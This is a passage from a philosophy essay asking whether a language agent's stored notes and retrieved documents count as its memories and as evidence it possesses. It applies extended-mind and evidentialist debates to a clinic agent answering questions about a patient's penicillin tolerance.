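Suppose a developer deletes a language agent's instruction to check web pages before relying on them. The agent now accepts whatever its searches return, so much more of the web passes the test for being part of its memory. If some pages list Sunday hours for the Mill Street pharmacy and others list it as closed on Sundays, the agent would have contradictory beliefs before reading any of them. Trust does seem to be part of believing, but it is hard to accept that an agent can gain so many beliefs by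 no longer checking what it finds.

### Coupling, introspection and location

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think the whole approach rests on a mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. The fallacy is to infer that an object is part of someone's cognition because it interacts closely with that person. A mathematician may need a pencil to work out a sum, but it doesn't follow that the pencil is part of her mind. Similarly, the clinic agent needs electricity to work, but nobody thinks the electricity supply is part of its memory. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, they also complain that their opponents pay too little attention to what makes a process cognitive.

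In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (a different Adams) and Chauncey Maher reply that this misdescribes the argument. The claim, they explain, is that the notebook and Otto's brain together make up a larger cognitive system, and nobody infers that the notebook is part of the brain. Similarly, the spinning weights that regulate a steam engine's speed are closely coupled to the throttle valve, and both are parts of the engine, but the weights are not part of the valve. Besides close interaction, the argument requires that the notebook do the same job as an accepted part of the mind.

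This answers the charge of fallacy, but Adams and Maher agree that a real question remains. A bungee jumper and his cord are closely coupled, yet none of his thinking takes place in the cord. They propose that a cognitive system must take responsibility for the meaning of what it does, which requires a kind of self-criticism. It is unclear whether any current agent does this, and a critic could be as doubtful about the model as about the store.

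Adams and Aizawa also object that marks in a notebook have meaning only by convention, whereas brain states have meaning of their own. Clark replies that we can think with mental images of diagrams, whose meaning is also conventional. He also imagines Martians who store pictures of printed words in their heads and read them later, and says we would count the pictures as part of their minds. If a model's internal states get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text, this objection gives no reason to treat its notes differently from those states.

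Gertler accepts that Otto's notebook is as much a part of his mind as the standing beliefs in his brain, but she concludes that neither is part of it, partly because of introspection. Suppose Otto has a twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease, and the two share one notebook. Each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. If the entries are beliefs, the twins share the very same beliefs, and Ingo can find out what Otto believes about the museum the same way Otto can, by looking in the notebook. But most people think that we each have a special kind of access to our own minds.

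A defender might say that Otto still has special access to the fact that *he* believes what the notebook says, since Ingo would also have to know that Otto relies on it. In Gertler's reply, someone secretly replaces the notebook for an hour with a copy that gives the address as 51st Street. If Otto reads the copy to find out what he believes, he gets it wrong, because an hour is too short for the copy to become part of his memory. So he also has to assume that he has the right notebook. Gertler concludes that only occurrent states, such as beliefs a person is thinking of now, are mental in the strict sense. This would rule out the clinic agent's whole store and leave at most what the model is processing.

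Clark and Chalmers say that this would reduce the self to a bundle of momentary states. Gertler replies that the states can still belong together because they have a common cause, as cars from the same factory do. Farkas, in *Two versions of the extended mind thesis*, points out that denying that standing beliefs are mental may not help, because we can still ask whose beliefs they are. Introspection is also a poor way to draw the boundary for a language agent. An operator can usually read the context window as easily as the notes file, so the agent's access to what it is processing may be no more special than its access to the store.

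Farkas also argues that people conflate two claims under the name "extended mind". The first is that the physical basis of a mind can be partly outside the body. She uses Clark's example of Diva, who loses the ability to divide numbers after a brain injury and regains it when doctors add an external silicon circuit. If Diva now divides just as before, the circuit's location hardly matters, and even Descartes could have accepted this. The claim is trivial for a language agent, because a company could split a model between two computers without affecting what the model believes.

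The second claim is that something can count as a belief even if it works differently from ordinary beliefs. Otto has to look up the address, and if the museum moves, he has to find and correct every related entry himself. Farkas notes that the issue would be the same if Otto asked an immaterial spirit instead of using a notebook. So it makes no difference whether the clinic keeps its store on the same machine as the model or in another country. The important question is how differently the store can work from ordinary memory before we should stop calling its contents beliefs.

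### The explosion of knowledge

If the standard is too loose, it implies that people know far more than they do. Ludwig (2014), in *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge*, imagines that Otto gets a phone and throws away his notebook because looking up addresses on Google is faster. It would be odd to say that this made him forget where the museum is. But if he still knows its address, he seems to know the address of nearly every other major museum too. Laura, who automatically checks Wikipedia for basic facts, would similarly know the populations of thousands of cities.

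Requiring past endorsement might block this result, since Laura didn't write Wikipedia. Ludwig therefore changes the case so that Laura edits Wikipedia in large batches and doesn't remember which articles she has updated. She has corrected the population of Tijuana but not Guadalajara. She looks up both figures in the same way and trusts them equally. If past endorsement is necessary, she knows Tijuana's population but not Guadalajara's. Yet Clark and Chalmers's main idea was that outside objects count as part of the mind because of what they do now, and the only difference between the two figures lies in the past.

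Ludwig thinks a defender can let history matter after all, find better conditions, or accept that Laura has millions of beliefs. He considers the last option less absurd than it sounds, because knowing many simple facts about Mexico is different from understanding the country. Farkas's examples make that option harder to accept. Lotte downloads a trusted 37-volume history and consults it whenever she faces a question about English history. Later, she passes her philosophy exams by repeating what a consultant tells her over a radio, and she understands every word. When her professor objects, she answers that the consultant's knowledge is part of her mind. Even setting the exams aside, we would hardly put Lotte on a par with a historian who had learned the subject.

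This problem is worse for agents with search tools. Ludwig limits the explosion to facts that are quick to find. Laura can see from the first sentence of Charles Darwin's article that he was born in 1809, but she would have to scroll to learn that he became secretary of the Geological Society in 1838. An agent can read the whole article in one step, so it may find both facts about equally quickly.

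The agent's notes and the web also reach the model in the same way, and a single search could return a mixture of the two. Otto treats his notebook differently from a library, but the agent is more like Laura with her two cities. If the agent's notes are beliefs because of how it uses them, and it uses web pages in the same way, then it already believes what a website reports about Lin's tolerance of penicillin, even though it has never searched the site. Yet of the places where the nurse's note might be, an unsearched website was the only one where it seemed clear that the agent did not have the evidence.

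In *Extended Belief and Extended Knowledge*, Wikforss (2014) tries to stop the explosion by distinguishing stored information from belief, which interacts directly with a person's other beliefs and desires. Inga wants to visit the museum, believes it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto wants to visit it, realises he doesn't remember the address, believes his notebook has it, looks, and trusts what he finds. Clark calls this description of Otto the "Otto 2-step" and replies that we could describe Inga the same way, as believing her memory holds the address and then consulting it. He says the extra beliefs are unnecessary in both cases, because Otto uses his notebook as automatically as Inga uses her memory.

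Wikforss's argument seems stronger. We can explain everything Inga does without supposing that she has a belief about her memory. But Otto also takes out his notebook, and we need to explain why. Wikforss quotes Chalmers's later admission that it is natural to say Otto did this because he didn't know the address. The objection applies directly to an agent whose model writes that it needs to check Lin's allergies and then requests a search. It is weaker when the program adds the note before the model produces anything, because the model takes no extra step that we need to explain.

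Wikforss also points out that beliefs normally change together. When the museum moved temporarily to Queens, Inga would have stopped believing that it was on 53rd Street and also that it was in Manhattan. Otto's notebook would have stayed the same until he corrected it, so if its entries were beliefs, he would have had contradictory beliefs. Farkas mentions two possible replies. An electronic organiser can update related entries automatically, and people also sometimes fail to connect their beliefs, for example when they plan to attend a lecture and see the dentist on the same afternoon.

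The first reply matters more for language agents, because developers can add routines that find and correct conflicting notes. If the agent learned that Lin had reacted badly to penicillin, such a routine would revise the old note and any treatment plans that relied on it, but other people's web pages would stay the same. Wikforss's test therefore separates notes from the web by how they work now, without appealing to who wrote them. One drawback is that a simple notes file, which changes only when the agent edits it, also fails the test. I think we should accept this drawback, because otherwise a search tool would give an agent beliefs about almost everything.

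### Which system is the subject

These arguments begin with a person, for whom anything beyond the skin counts as external. For a language agent, what counts as external depends on which thing remembers Lin. It could be the model, the whole system of model, store, tools and program, or a single session, which starts when the program gives the model its first input and ends when the task is over.

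If the subject is the assembly, the store is already inside it, as Inga's memory is inside Inga, so we don't need to show that the mind extends anywhere. We still need to show that the store works as a memory, because being part of the assembly isn't enough. A hospital's basement archive is part of the hospital even if nobody ever opens it. Clark and Chalmers end by describing Otto as a system made up of a body and outside resources. Harris (2019) points out in *Whose (Extended) Mind Is It, Anyway?* that discussions of the extended mind often leave unclear whether the person's own mental states depend partly on the notebook or whether the person and notebook form a larger system with mental states of its own.

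Treating the assembly as the agent puts the store inside the agent and leaves the web outside, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of the explosion of beliefs. If the clinic copied all of Wikipedia onto its own server, the articles would be inside the assembly, and we would still need something like Wikforss's test to avoid saying that the agent had gained millions of beliefs overnight.

If the subject is the model, we need the argument from Otto, and it probably fails. The same model can serve many customers at once, each with a separate store. In most of its uses it receives nothing from the clinic, so it lacks the constant access to Lin's record that Otto has to his notebook. The model also has no obvious counterpart to Inga. Everyone in the original debate except people like Gertler agrees that Inga has standing beliefs in her brain, and the argument extends that conclusion to Otto.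 For a model, the closest comparison would be facts in its weights, and philosophers disagree about whether those are beliefs.

The economist Herbert Simon suggested treating even human memory as an outside resource that the real inner processes search. Clark and Chalmers liked that this puts memory and notebooks on the same footing, but thought most people would find the resulting mind too small. Taking the model as the subject of the agent's beliefs makes the mind small in much the same way, because it leaves out the external store.

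A single session is an intermediate case. It may rely on the store constantly, but earlier sessions wrote most of the notes, so those notes do not meet the condition of past endorsement.

To test these answers, suppose the clinic replaces its model but keeps the store, the tools and the connecting program. A doctor then asks which antibiotic is safe for Lin. The program retrieves the nurse's note, and the agent recommends penicillin because of it. If the subject is the assembly, the agent still remembers Lin despite having a new part, but if the subject is the model, the new model has read a record it didn't help make.

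The conditions of constant use, easy availability and automatic endorsement could all hold from the moment of the change. Ludwig thinks a consistent defender of the extended mind should drop the condition of past endorsement. A defender who does so would have to say that the new model believed the note on Friday night, before it had processed a word about Lin. That seems wrong about the model, though it is quite natural to say that the clinic's agent still believed the note.

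The new model may also interpret the old notes differently. Suppose the agent once saved "penicillin x2, fine" to record that Lin had taken the drug twice without a reaction. If the new model interprets this as approval for a double dose, the same file will lead to a dangerous mistake. Stored files serve as memories only if the agent can interpret them correctly, so it can lose some of what it remembered even if every file survives.

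For most questions about the clinic, the assembly seems the best choice of subject. It receives the doctor's question, recommends the drug and can later correct its records. Shanahan also found it more natural to attribute beliefs to a whole system than to the model inside it. But a developer testing two models with the same store may have good reason to ask what each model does with the notes.

### From memory to evidence

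If Lin's note is part of the agent's memory, it doesn't follow that the agent has the note as evidence. We need a further premise, such as:

> Whatever is in an agent's memory is evidence that the agent has.

This is the wide view of evidence possession. Someone who holds the narrow view will reject it even for Inga. While she is thinking about lunch, she may have a standing belief about the museum's address, but on the narrow view the address is not then part of her evidence.

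The extended mind thesis removes one obstacle for internalists who require evidence to be mental. As Wikforss points out, "internal" can mean "mental" for them, wherever the mental state is. Carter and Palermos argue in *Active Externalism and Epistemic Internalism* that an extended mind is compatible in principle with internalism about justification. An internalist can therefore count the note as evidence if it is one of the agent's mental states, though this doesn't settle whether it is evidence the agent has.

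Some philosophers would also require a reason to trust the store. According to a review of *Extended Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Carter and Kallestrup require someone to endorse the resource's reliability in a way that is reliable and not circular. Otto can't meet this condition by reading in his notebook that the notebook is reliable. Similarly, a saved note that "all patient records are accurate" wouldn't help the clinic agent, although an independent check of the records might. False and forged notes also raise the question of whether evidence has to be true.

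How strong the further premise must be depends on why we counted the note as memory. If the note passed Clark and Chalmers's tests, the agent can readily call it up, and the moderate view may be enough to make it evidence. If we counted it only because the store is part of the assembly, it could be one of thousands of notes that no likely question would bring up. It would then count as evidence the agent has about Lin only on the wide view.

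## How easily information must be reached to count as possessed

People store far more than they can recall at any given moment, so evidentialists have to say how accessible stored information must be before a person has it as evidence. Richard Feldman calls everything in a person's mind, including beliefs and experiences she isn't thinking about, her total possible evidence. The narrow, moderate and wide views disagree about how much of this she has as evidence. Perrine (2018), in *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession*, argues that none of the three views works.

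### The narrow and wide views

Feldman holds the narrow view, on which a person's evidence at a time consists only of the mental states she is then thinking about. Its main attraction is that it needs no cut-off for how much effort a memory can take to recall and still count as evidence. A broader view does need one, because almost any memory might come back with enough time and the right prompting, and it is hard to see why what's reasonable to believe should change at exactly that point.

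But the narrow view seems to leave people with very little knowledge. Perrine knows, even in a dreamless sleep, that he lives in China and that he is a brother. Evidentialists usually accept that knowledge requires justification. If only current thoughts can justify a belief, Perrine's beliefs about his home and family aren't justified while he sleeps, so they aren't knowledge. In *Prospects for Evidentialism*, Beddor raises a related worry about people who are awake. If none of our tacit knowledge is evidence, none of it can affect whether our other beliefs are justified.

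Feldman and Conee, in *Internalism Defended*, suggest that the word "justified" has two senses. In the basic sense, only current conscious evidence justifies a belief. In the second, dispositional sense, reasons in a person's memory can justify her stored beliefs. Perrine replies that we don't talk about knowledge as if it came in two kinds, since when we learn that a man was asleep, we don't take back our claim that he knew his address. He adds that if dispositional knowledge isn't really knowledge, the sleeper still doesn't know where he lives, and if it is, he knows something that he isn't justified in believing.

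A defender of the narrow view can say that dispositional knowledge requires only dispositional justification. I think this answers the dilemma, but it means stored reasons have most of the importance that defenders of the narrow view denied them. The remaining disagreement with the moderate view is largely about which sense of "justified" is basic.

On the wide view, a person's evidence is all the information she has stored. This explains how people can know things while asleep, and it needs no cut-off either. Kevin McCain, another evidentialist, rejects the view because of a case called Deep Memory. Sara, who is in her thirties, has a stored memory that it rained on the third of March when she was three, but she could recall this only after years of training and therapy. The wide view implies that she is justified now in believing that it rained that day, which seems wrong. A defender could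 reply that the belief is justified for her but that she couldn't hold it in a well-founded way, because she can't base it on the memory.

That reply doesn't help with an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A man has good reason to think that television newscasters are generally reliable. Fifteen years ago, he learned from a trustworthy source that one of them, Mick Stuppagin, nearly always gets the news wrong. The information is still in his long-term memory, but he can't recall it. When asked about Mick, he concludes that Mick is reliable. On the wide view, this belief is unjustified, however carefully he thinks about it. A defender can say that he is unjustified but blameless. Still, if evidentialism is a theory of what it is reasonable for him to believe, it is odd that he couldn't work out what that is, however long he thought.

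Language agents make similar mistakes. In *MemFail* (2026), a test of memory systems for language models, one system was told that Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. Asked whether she would write one from a distant resort, the system retrieved a vaguer memory, that she writes during "certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe". The correct answer was no. On the wide view, the agent had the evidence for "no" and went against it, while on the narrow view, "maybe" was a sensible response to the evidence it had. The narrow view seems better here, because the model reasoned well enough from what it received and the mistake was in the search.

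### The moderate view and Perrine's cases

McCain wants a view on which the sleeper has his evidence but Sara doesn't have hers. On his moderate view, having evidence is a relation between a person, a piece of information and a question that it bears on. The person has the information as evidence on the question if and only if she is currently aware of it or is disposed to bring it to mind when she reflects on the question. In a review that shares its title with McCain's book, *Evidentialism and Epistemic Justification*, Long points out that this departs from Feldman's published view. The best argument for McCain's view is that it fits the easy cases, since Perrine would remember where he lives if he thought about it and Sara would not remember the rain.

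Perrine objects that people can have evidence they rarely think of. He imagines Ray, a racist and leading researcher on child development whose own studies conclusively support one of his beliefs about children of a certain race. Ray remembers the studies and could summarise them if asked. But when he reflects on why the belief is true, he thinks of his racist reasons and almost never of the studies. On McCain's definition, the studies are not part of Ray's evidence for this belief. Yet a court could call him as an expert witness because he has that evidence.

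McCain could reply that a lawyer would ask what Ray's studies found, and that Ray is disposed to remember them when he considers *that* question. But the studies support their conclusion equally well whichever question reminds him of them. Perrine therefore considers requiring only that the person be *able* to recall the information by reflecting on the question, whether or not she tends to.

Language agents can resemble Ray. *Memory in the Loop* reports an experiment in which agents had to keep track of five facts over a six-turn conversation, using a memory they could write to and read. Across twenty runs, the store kept all 244 items the agents wrote and answered every query. Yet the agents lost points because they wrote too much and looked things up too little, and their average scores ranged from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 5, depending on the model. A silent check that blocked duplicate notes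 raised the averages to between 4.8 and 5.0. On McCain's definition, the check gave the agents more evidence but no new information. It seems better to say, as the weaker condition implies, that they had the evidence all along and the check helped them use it.

Even the ability to reflect is too strict a requirement for some people. Hal, for example, has a very short attention span and can't follow a line of thought. He has often visited his sister Monique, and whenever someone asks where she lives, he remembers the visits and says Nashville. When he is busy with something else, he can't decide to reflect on where she lives, so the weaker condition implies that he doesn't then have his memories of Nashville as evidence. Perrine says the same problem arises for animals and small children. He weakens the condition again, so that Hal has the evidence if he could bring it to mind once something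 directed his attention to the question.

A defender of the ability condition could say that "reflecting" includes answering someone else's question, but this amounts to accepting the change. Most language agents need the change too. The clinic agent does nothing between requests, so it can't turn its attention to Lin on its own, but the program would search the store if a doctor asked about her. Unless we allow for prompting from outside, an idle agent has no stored evidence at all.

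Perrine's final cases are a problem for all three views. Emmett, an expert bird watcher, sees a male goldfinch on a mountain range where goldfinches don't normally live. Later, while he naps at camp, he still knows that he saw a goldfinch, but nothing else in his mind seems to support this belief. He isn't thinking about birds, and his other beliefs suggest that there should be no goldfinches there. Sidra, a logic student, finds it obvious that "A and B" implies "A", and then goes to play volleyball. If a belief can't be evidence for itself, Emmett and Sidra have no evidence for what they believe. Evidentialists would then have to deny that Emmett and Sidra know these things, even if they adopted the narrow or wide view.

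McCain could reply that Emmett has a disposition to recollect the goldfinch, or more exactly, to bring the proposition to mind as something he knows. He gave this kind of answer to a similar case of Andrew Moon's. Perrine asks what this disposition is. It might be a stored belief that he knows he saw a goldfinch, but people don't usually form beliefs about their own beliefs whenever they see something. Or it might be a tendency to form such a belief later, but a tendency like that doesn't yet represent the world as being any way, so on McCain's own account it can't be evidence.

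Feldman and Conee suggest that someone who has forgotten where she read that broccoli is healthy can rely on her stored belief that her memory is generally accurate. Emmett probably has such a belief too. But that belief supports nothing about goldfinches unless he also has the information that he remembers one, and Perrine doubts that he has this while asleep. Weatherson (2015) offers a more promising solution in *Memory, Belief and Time*. He argues that facts about the past can themselves be retained evidence, and that a person's evidence doesn't depend only on how she is now. Emmett could then keep the fact that he saw a goldfinch as evidence without another mental state to support it. Internalists can't accept this, because it means that two people who are now exactly alike could have different evidence.

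An agent can end up in Emmett's position if it concludes from a conversation with the nurse that Lin tolerates penicillin, saves only the conclusion and loses the conversation. Developers can prevent this by saving the source with the conclusion. The Smallville agents already do something similar, since every entry in their memory stream has a timestamp (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2024, *A Case for AI Consciousness*). A record that the nurse reported Lin's tolerance on Tuesday is separate from the belief that Lin tolerates penicillin, and supports it.

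### The context window and what an agent is thinking of

The most natural way to apply these views to a language agent is to match the narrow view to the context window, the moderate view to the window plus whatever retrieval would return if the question arose, and the wide view to the whole store. The match between the narrow view and the context window is only approximate.

Suppose the program puts all of Lin's medical records, several hundred pages, into the model's context window. The model processes every token, but that doesn't show that it is considering each one. We wouldn't say that a doctor with the same records open on her desk was thinking about every line. Agents like those in Smallville consider only their highest-ranked memories when they decide what to do, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a redesigned version in which only 50 items at a time could enter a central workspace.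 A short list like this is much closer to what a person has in mind than several hundred pages of records.

The word "occurrent" is also ambiguous. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, points out that some philosophers use it to mean "conscious" and others to mean "active". In his example, he realises he needs food for a party, pictures a shop called The Market and goes there. His belief that The Market sells food is active, because it guides him, but it needn't be conscious. If the narrow view requires consciousness, an unconscious agent has no evidence, regardless of what is in its context window. If the view requires only activity, an item in the window counts as evidence the agent has if it influences the agent's reasoning or action, and not otherwise.

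Information can also be active without being in the window. When asked about penicillin, the model may use knowledge of related drugs from its weights. If thinking of something means actively using it, the model is thinking of those facts as much as of anything in the documents. Lin's history, however, can reach the model only through the window. So on the narrow view, information about Lin must be in the window to count as the agent's evidence, and it may also have to be active.

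The wide view is in some ways easier to apply to agents than to people. Frise reviews psychological research showing that human memory mostly keeps fragments and the gist of experiences, and rebuilds the rest when a person remembers, partly from the situation that prompts the memory. It is therefore unclear exactly what information Sara has stored. With an agent, we can usually open the file and read it, though the file may hold less than the agent originally received. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) compares memory systems that store whole conversations with ones that store facts extracted from them, and finds that extracted facts are easier to retrieve but lose detail. If the agent saves "Lin tolerates penicillin" and discards the dates and doses, it no longer has them even on the wide view.

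### How wording affects possession

Suppose penicillin is the usual antibiotic for Lin's infection, and the program copies the five closest documents into the window, so $k=5$. One doctor asks, "Can Lin have the usual antibiotic?" Five general documents about the infection and its treatment match this question more closely than the nurse's note does, so the note ranks sixth and stays in the store. Another doctor asks, "Is penicillin safe for Lin?" This time the note ranks second, behind only her registration form, and goes into the window.

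The table assumes that the agent searches once, using the doctor's exact words, although it could search again with different ones.

| View | Does the agent have the note when it ranks sixth? | Does it have the note when it ranks second? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, with "thinking of" read as "in the window" | No | Yes |
| Moderate, as McCain defines it | No | Yes |
| Moderate, requiring only an ability to bring it to mind | Yes, because it could search again | Yes |
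| Wide | Yes | Yes |

The narrow view's answers aren't surprising, because on that view evidence changes whenever a person's thoughts do. The result is harder for McCain to explain, because he makes possession relative to a question, and both doctors are asking about the same fact, whether Lin can safely take penicillin. To explain why the agent has the note in one case and not the other, he would have to make possession relative to the question's wording as well.

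Wording also affects what people remember, as in the studies Frise describes in which leading questions changed people's memories. Asking people to picture the scene of an event, or to go through it in a different order, can bring back information that seemed lost. But someone who can't remember something will often try several ways of reminding herself, unlike an agent that searches only once.

A natural repair is to count the agent as having the note if its search would return it for most reasonable wordings of the question. Suppose there are 20 reasonable wordings, and the note is among the top five results for 12 of them. The agent then has the note whichever wording the doctor uses. If the search returned it for only 8, the agent would have the note only once it was in the context window. The boundary at half is arbitrary, but I don't think this is a serious objection, because "readily"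 is also vague when applied to people.

Deciding which wordings belong on the list is harder. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) used a language model to reword questions from a standard test. When the model had the correct answers as a guide, a question-answering system got 36.4% of the reworded questions exactly right, compared with 37.0% of the originals. Without the answers as a guide, the figure fell to 27.4%, because many of the new questions no longer asked quite the same thing. If the clinic's list included questions like these, some failures to find Lin's note would be correct because the question had changed.

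A list can also leave out the way some patients write. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026), retrieval worked better for patients' questions in White Mainstream English than for questions in African American Language. The gap stayed about the same whether the system returned one document or a hundred. It appeared both when a program rewrote the same questions in the other dialect and when researchers compared questions people had written themselves. The two comparisons have different weaknesses, since the rewritten questions sometimes sounded unnatural and the real ones weren't matched for content. If 15 of the 20 wordings were in White Mainstream English, the agent could meet the condition while usually missing the note for patients who write in African American Language. The condition should therefore require success for each group of likely users, not only on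 average.

Even with a good list, possession will depend on the search method. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) tested two systems for searching a scientific catalogue, using reworded questions. One scored 70 out of 100 for finding the right items among its top ten results, while the other scored 37. These averages don't measure how reliably either system would find a particular item, but they suggest that agents that search the same store in different ways could have different evidence. The number of other documents matters too. If the clinic adds ten leaflets about penicillin, Lin's note could drop out of the top five for most wordings, even though the note hasn't changed. Human memory has a similar limitation, since Frise notes that recalling one thing can make people less likely to recall related things.

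The most serious problem is the 8 wordings that fail to retrieve the note. If the doctor uses one of them, the agent may choose another antibiotic. On the repaired view, the agent had the note and so ignored evidence it had, even though nothing in the window favoured penicillin. A nurse's memory can also fail for a moment, and we may still say that she knew about Lin. But we say this partly because she would probably remember if she tried again, and the agent doesn't try again.

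Developers can make it try again. *CQC-RAG* (2026) describes a system that searches with several rewordings of a question and checks the results for consistency. If the clinic's program picked four different wordings at random from the 20, the probability that at least one would find the note is

$$1-\frac{8}{20}\times\frac{7}{19}\times\frac{6}{18}\times\frac{5}{17}\approx 0.986$$

The chance of finding the right document is 0.6 with one wording and would be about 0.85 with two. Real rewordings wouldn't be random and would tend to fail together, so the benefit would probably be smaller. In the tests of *CQC-RAG* on quiz questions, accuracy was highest with two rewordings, at 60.29%, and fell slightly to 59.26% with ten. These figures measure correct answers, not how often the system found the right document, but they suggest that a developer needs only a few rewordings.

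The doctor's wording makes little difference for an agent that searches this way, so the moderate view gives a consistent answer about what evidence the agent has. The "most reasonable wordings" condition also gives a consistent answer for an agent that searches only once, but that answer describes a typical search and may be wrong about the search the agent actually made.

### Stored notes and searchable pages

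A web search may find a page about Lin as easily as the program finds a note. Taken literally, the last version of the moderate view then implies that the agent possesses both, since it could bring either into the window if a doctor asked. McCain and Perrine avoid this consequence for people because their definitions apply only to information already in the person's mind. Applying that restriction to an agent needs a defence, because its notes and web pages both arrive as text in the same window.

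Feldman and Conee distinguish having evidence stored in memory from having only the potential to acquire it. They are responding to Alvin Goldman's example of a train passenger who has woken from a nap but hasn't opened his eyes. The passenger could learn about the landscape just by opening them, but he isn't yet justified in believing anything about its details. Feldman and Conee say he has only the potential to acquire evidence. Beddor makes a similar point about Clara, who has never examined or heard about a tree with 52 rings. The rings are excellent evidence that the tree is 52 years old, but Clara doesn't have that evidence.

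Effort can't explain this difference between memory and perception, since opening your eyes is easier than remembering most people's names. If effort were what mattered, a web page that one search would find would count more clearly as evidence than a note that took five attempts to find. Effort may still explain why Sara doesn't have her memory of the rain as evidence.

Reliability of access is no better a test of possession. Websites go offline, change their contents and drop down the search rankings, so an agent may be less likely to find a page than one of its own notes. But this difference is a matter of degree and can be reversed. A national drug database might answer 999 of every 1,000 searches, while the clinic's own store loses notes in a badly designed clean-up. We wouldn't conclude that the agent has the whole database as evidence but lacks its own notes.

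Prior storage is a better candidate, but only if it means more than being on the clinic's computer. Suppose the clinic downloads a website overnight and the agent processes none of it. When the agent first retrieves a page, it learns something, just as it would have before the download. But if the agent read the nurse's note on Monday, used it in a treatment plan and saved it, then it recalls something when it retrieves the note on Thursday. The agent would forget something if the note were deleted, but would lose only a chance to learn if someone deleted a page it had never read.

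I think this is a difference in principle, though it doesn't exactly match the difference between notes and web pages. A note that the nurse typed straight into the store, and that the agent has never processed, is like the unread page. Someone who treats the whole assembly as the subject might object that the agent took in the note as soon as the nurse saved it. But by that standard it also took in the downloaded website, which brings back the explosion of knowledge.

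Internalists will object that what happened on Monday can't affect the agent's evidence on Thursday unless it left some trace in the agent. It often does leave one, such as a treatment plan based on the note or a record of when the agent read it. But if the two stores are identical, an internalist has to treat their notes alike, while Weatherson can say that only one of the agents has retained evidence.

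An agent can make a mistake by failing to search even when the missing page isn't part of its evidence. McGrath argues in *Evidentialism and Having Evidence* that epistemic justification and epistemic obligation are not equivalent, so an agent could have a justified belief about Lin and still have a duty to check it.

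## Whether evidence must be known or well founded

Suppose the clinic agent has nothing on file about Lin and penicillin, guesses that she once took it without a reaction, and saves the guess as a note. A week later it retrieves the note and concludes that a closely related drug is safe for her. The note was easy to retrieve and the inference is sensible, but the agent has no better evidence about the second drug than it had before it guessed. Schroeder (2009), in *what does it take to ‘have’ a reason?*, treats it as a truism that adopting an unjustified belief gives you no better evidence for what follows from it.

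Ease of access can't explain this, because the agent had easy access to its guess. Feldman therefore adds an acceptability condition to his account of having evidence. A person has something as evidence only if she believes it, or could believe it, rationally or with justification. The guess fails this condition, so the agent never had it as evidence.

The truism needs one qualification. On Schroeder's view, someone like Alfred, who has excellent grounds for a belief but holds it for a bad reason, still has justification for believing what follows from it. Similarly, if the agent wrote its note carelessly but also had a reliable laboratory report about Lin, it would still have justification to draw further conclusions.

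### Missing or defeated evidence

Schroeder doubts that the truism supports an acceptability condition, because he thinks that ordinary facts about defeat already explain it. Slightly simplified, his argument runs:

1. If an agent has no justification for a belief, it has insufficient reason to hold that belief.
2. An agent with insufficient reason to hold a belief has conclusive reason not to hold it.
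3. An agent with conclusive reason not to believe something has conclusive reason not to rely on it when reasoning about anything else.
4. It is irrational for an agent to rely on something when it has conclusive reason not to.
5. A belief helps to justify another belief only if it is rational to rely on the first in reasoning about the second.
6. So a belief without justification doesn't help to justify any other belief.

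These steps are all compatible with the agent having the content of its unjustified belief as evidence. The clinic agent could have its guess as evidence about the related drug, but that evidence would inevitably be defeated. This defeat is unusually broad, because a lack of justification undercuts a belief as evidence for everything. By contrast, learning that a bird nests in Antarctica undercuts the fact that it is a bird as evidence that it flies, but not as evidence that it has feathers.

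The agent may have weak evidence about the second drug even if it seems to have none. Schroeder distrusts such intuitions because people easily mistake weak evidence for no evidence. Suppose you see Tom leave a library, pull a book from under his shirt and run off. You have evidence that Tom stole it. Philosophers usually say that you lose this evidence if you know that Tom has an identical twin. But if you know that there is also a third identical sibling, you have even less reason to suspect Tom, so you must have had some reason when there were only two.

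Both explanations imply that the agent shouldn't rely on its guess, but Schroeder thinks the choice between them matters because of perception. We hold beliefs for reasons, which is why they can be justified or unjustified, but we don't have experiences for reasons. If only justified beliefs could give people evidence, a belief that comes straight from seeing something green would rest on no evidence. Schroeder therefore explores a weaker requirement, on which a person has a proposition as evidence if she is in any state that presents it as true, whether a belief or a perceptual experience.

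A retrieved note is in some ways more like an experience than a belief, since the program puts it in the context window without the agent first judging it. If evidence need not be known or well founded, the agent could have the note's content as evidence as soon as it took the note to be true, and any sign that the note was unreliable would be a defeater. But text doesn't present its content as true merely by being in the window, and it is uncertain whether models reliably mark claims as true or false.

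### Evidence that turns out to be false

Schroeder (2007), in *Having reasons*, rejects what he calls the factoring account, the natural view that when an agent has evidence, there is some evidence and the agent has it. The account fits having an opera ticket, because the ticket exists whether or not anyone holds it. Schroeder thinks that having evidence is more like having a father. A man is your father only because of how he is related to you, and you don't have a father by getting hold of someone who was already a father.

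His main example is Bernie, who has asked for a gin and tonic at a party and is holding a glass of gasoline. Bernie has a reason to take a sip, since it would be strange if he asked for the drink, thought he had it and felt no inclination to taste it. The reason can't be that the glass contains gin and tonic, because it doesn't. It might be that Bernie believes it does, but a well-informed friend listing the pros and cons of drinking from the glass wouldn't count his belief as a pro. Bernie also needn't have thought about his own beliefs, so he may not have the fact that he believes this in the way he has other reasons.

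Schroeder concludes that there are two evidence relations. Objective evidence must be true, but nobody has to be aware of it. Subjective evidence must be within the agent's grasp, but it can be false.

If the nurse wrote Lin's note in the wrong file and Lin actually reacted badly, the clinic agent is in a position like Bernie's. On the factoring account, the agent's evidence can't include the claim that Lin had no reaction, because that claim is false. A defender of the account can reply that the agent's evidence is that a note reports no reaction. This reply is better than the corresponding one about Bernie's belief, because a doctor who didn't know Lin's history would count the note in favour of penicillin. It is still uncertain whether the agent has registered that it is reading a note. That depends partly on whether the connecting program labels the text as a patient record or copies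 in a bare sentence.

### Knowledge, being in a position to know, and awareness

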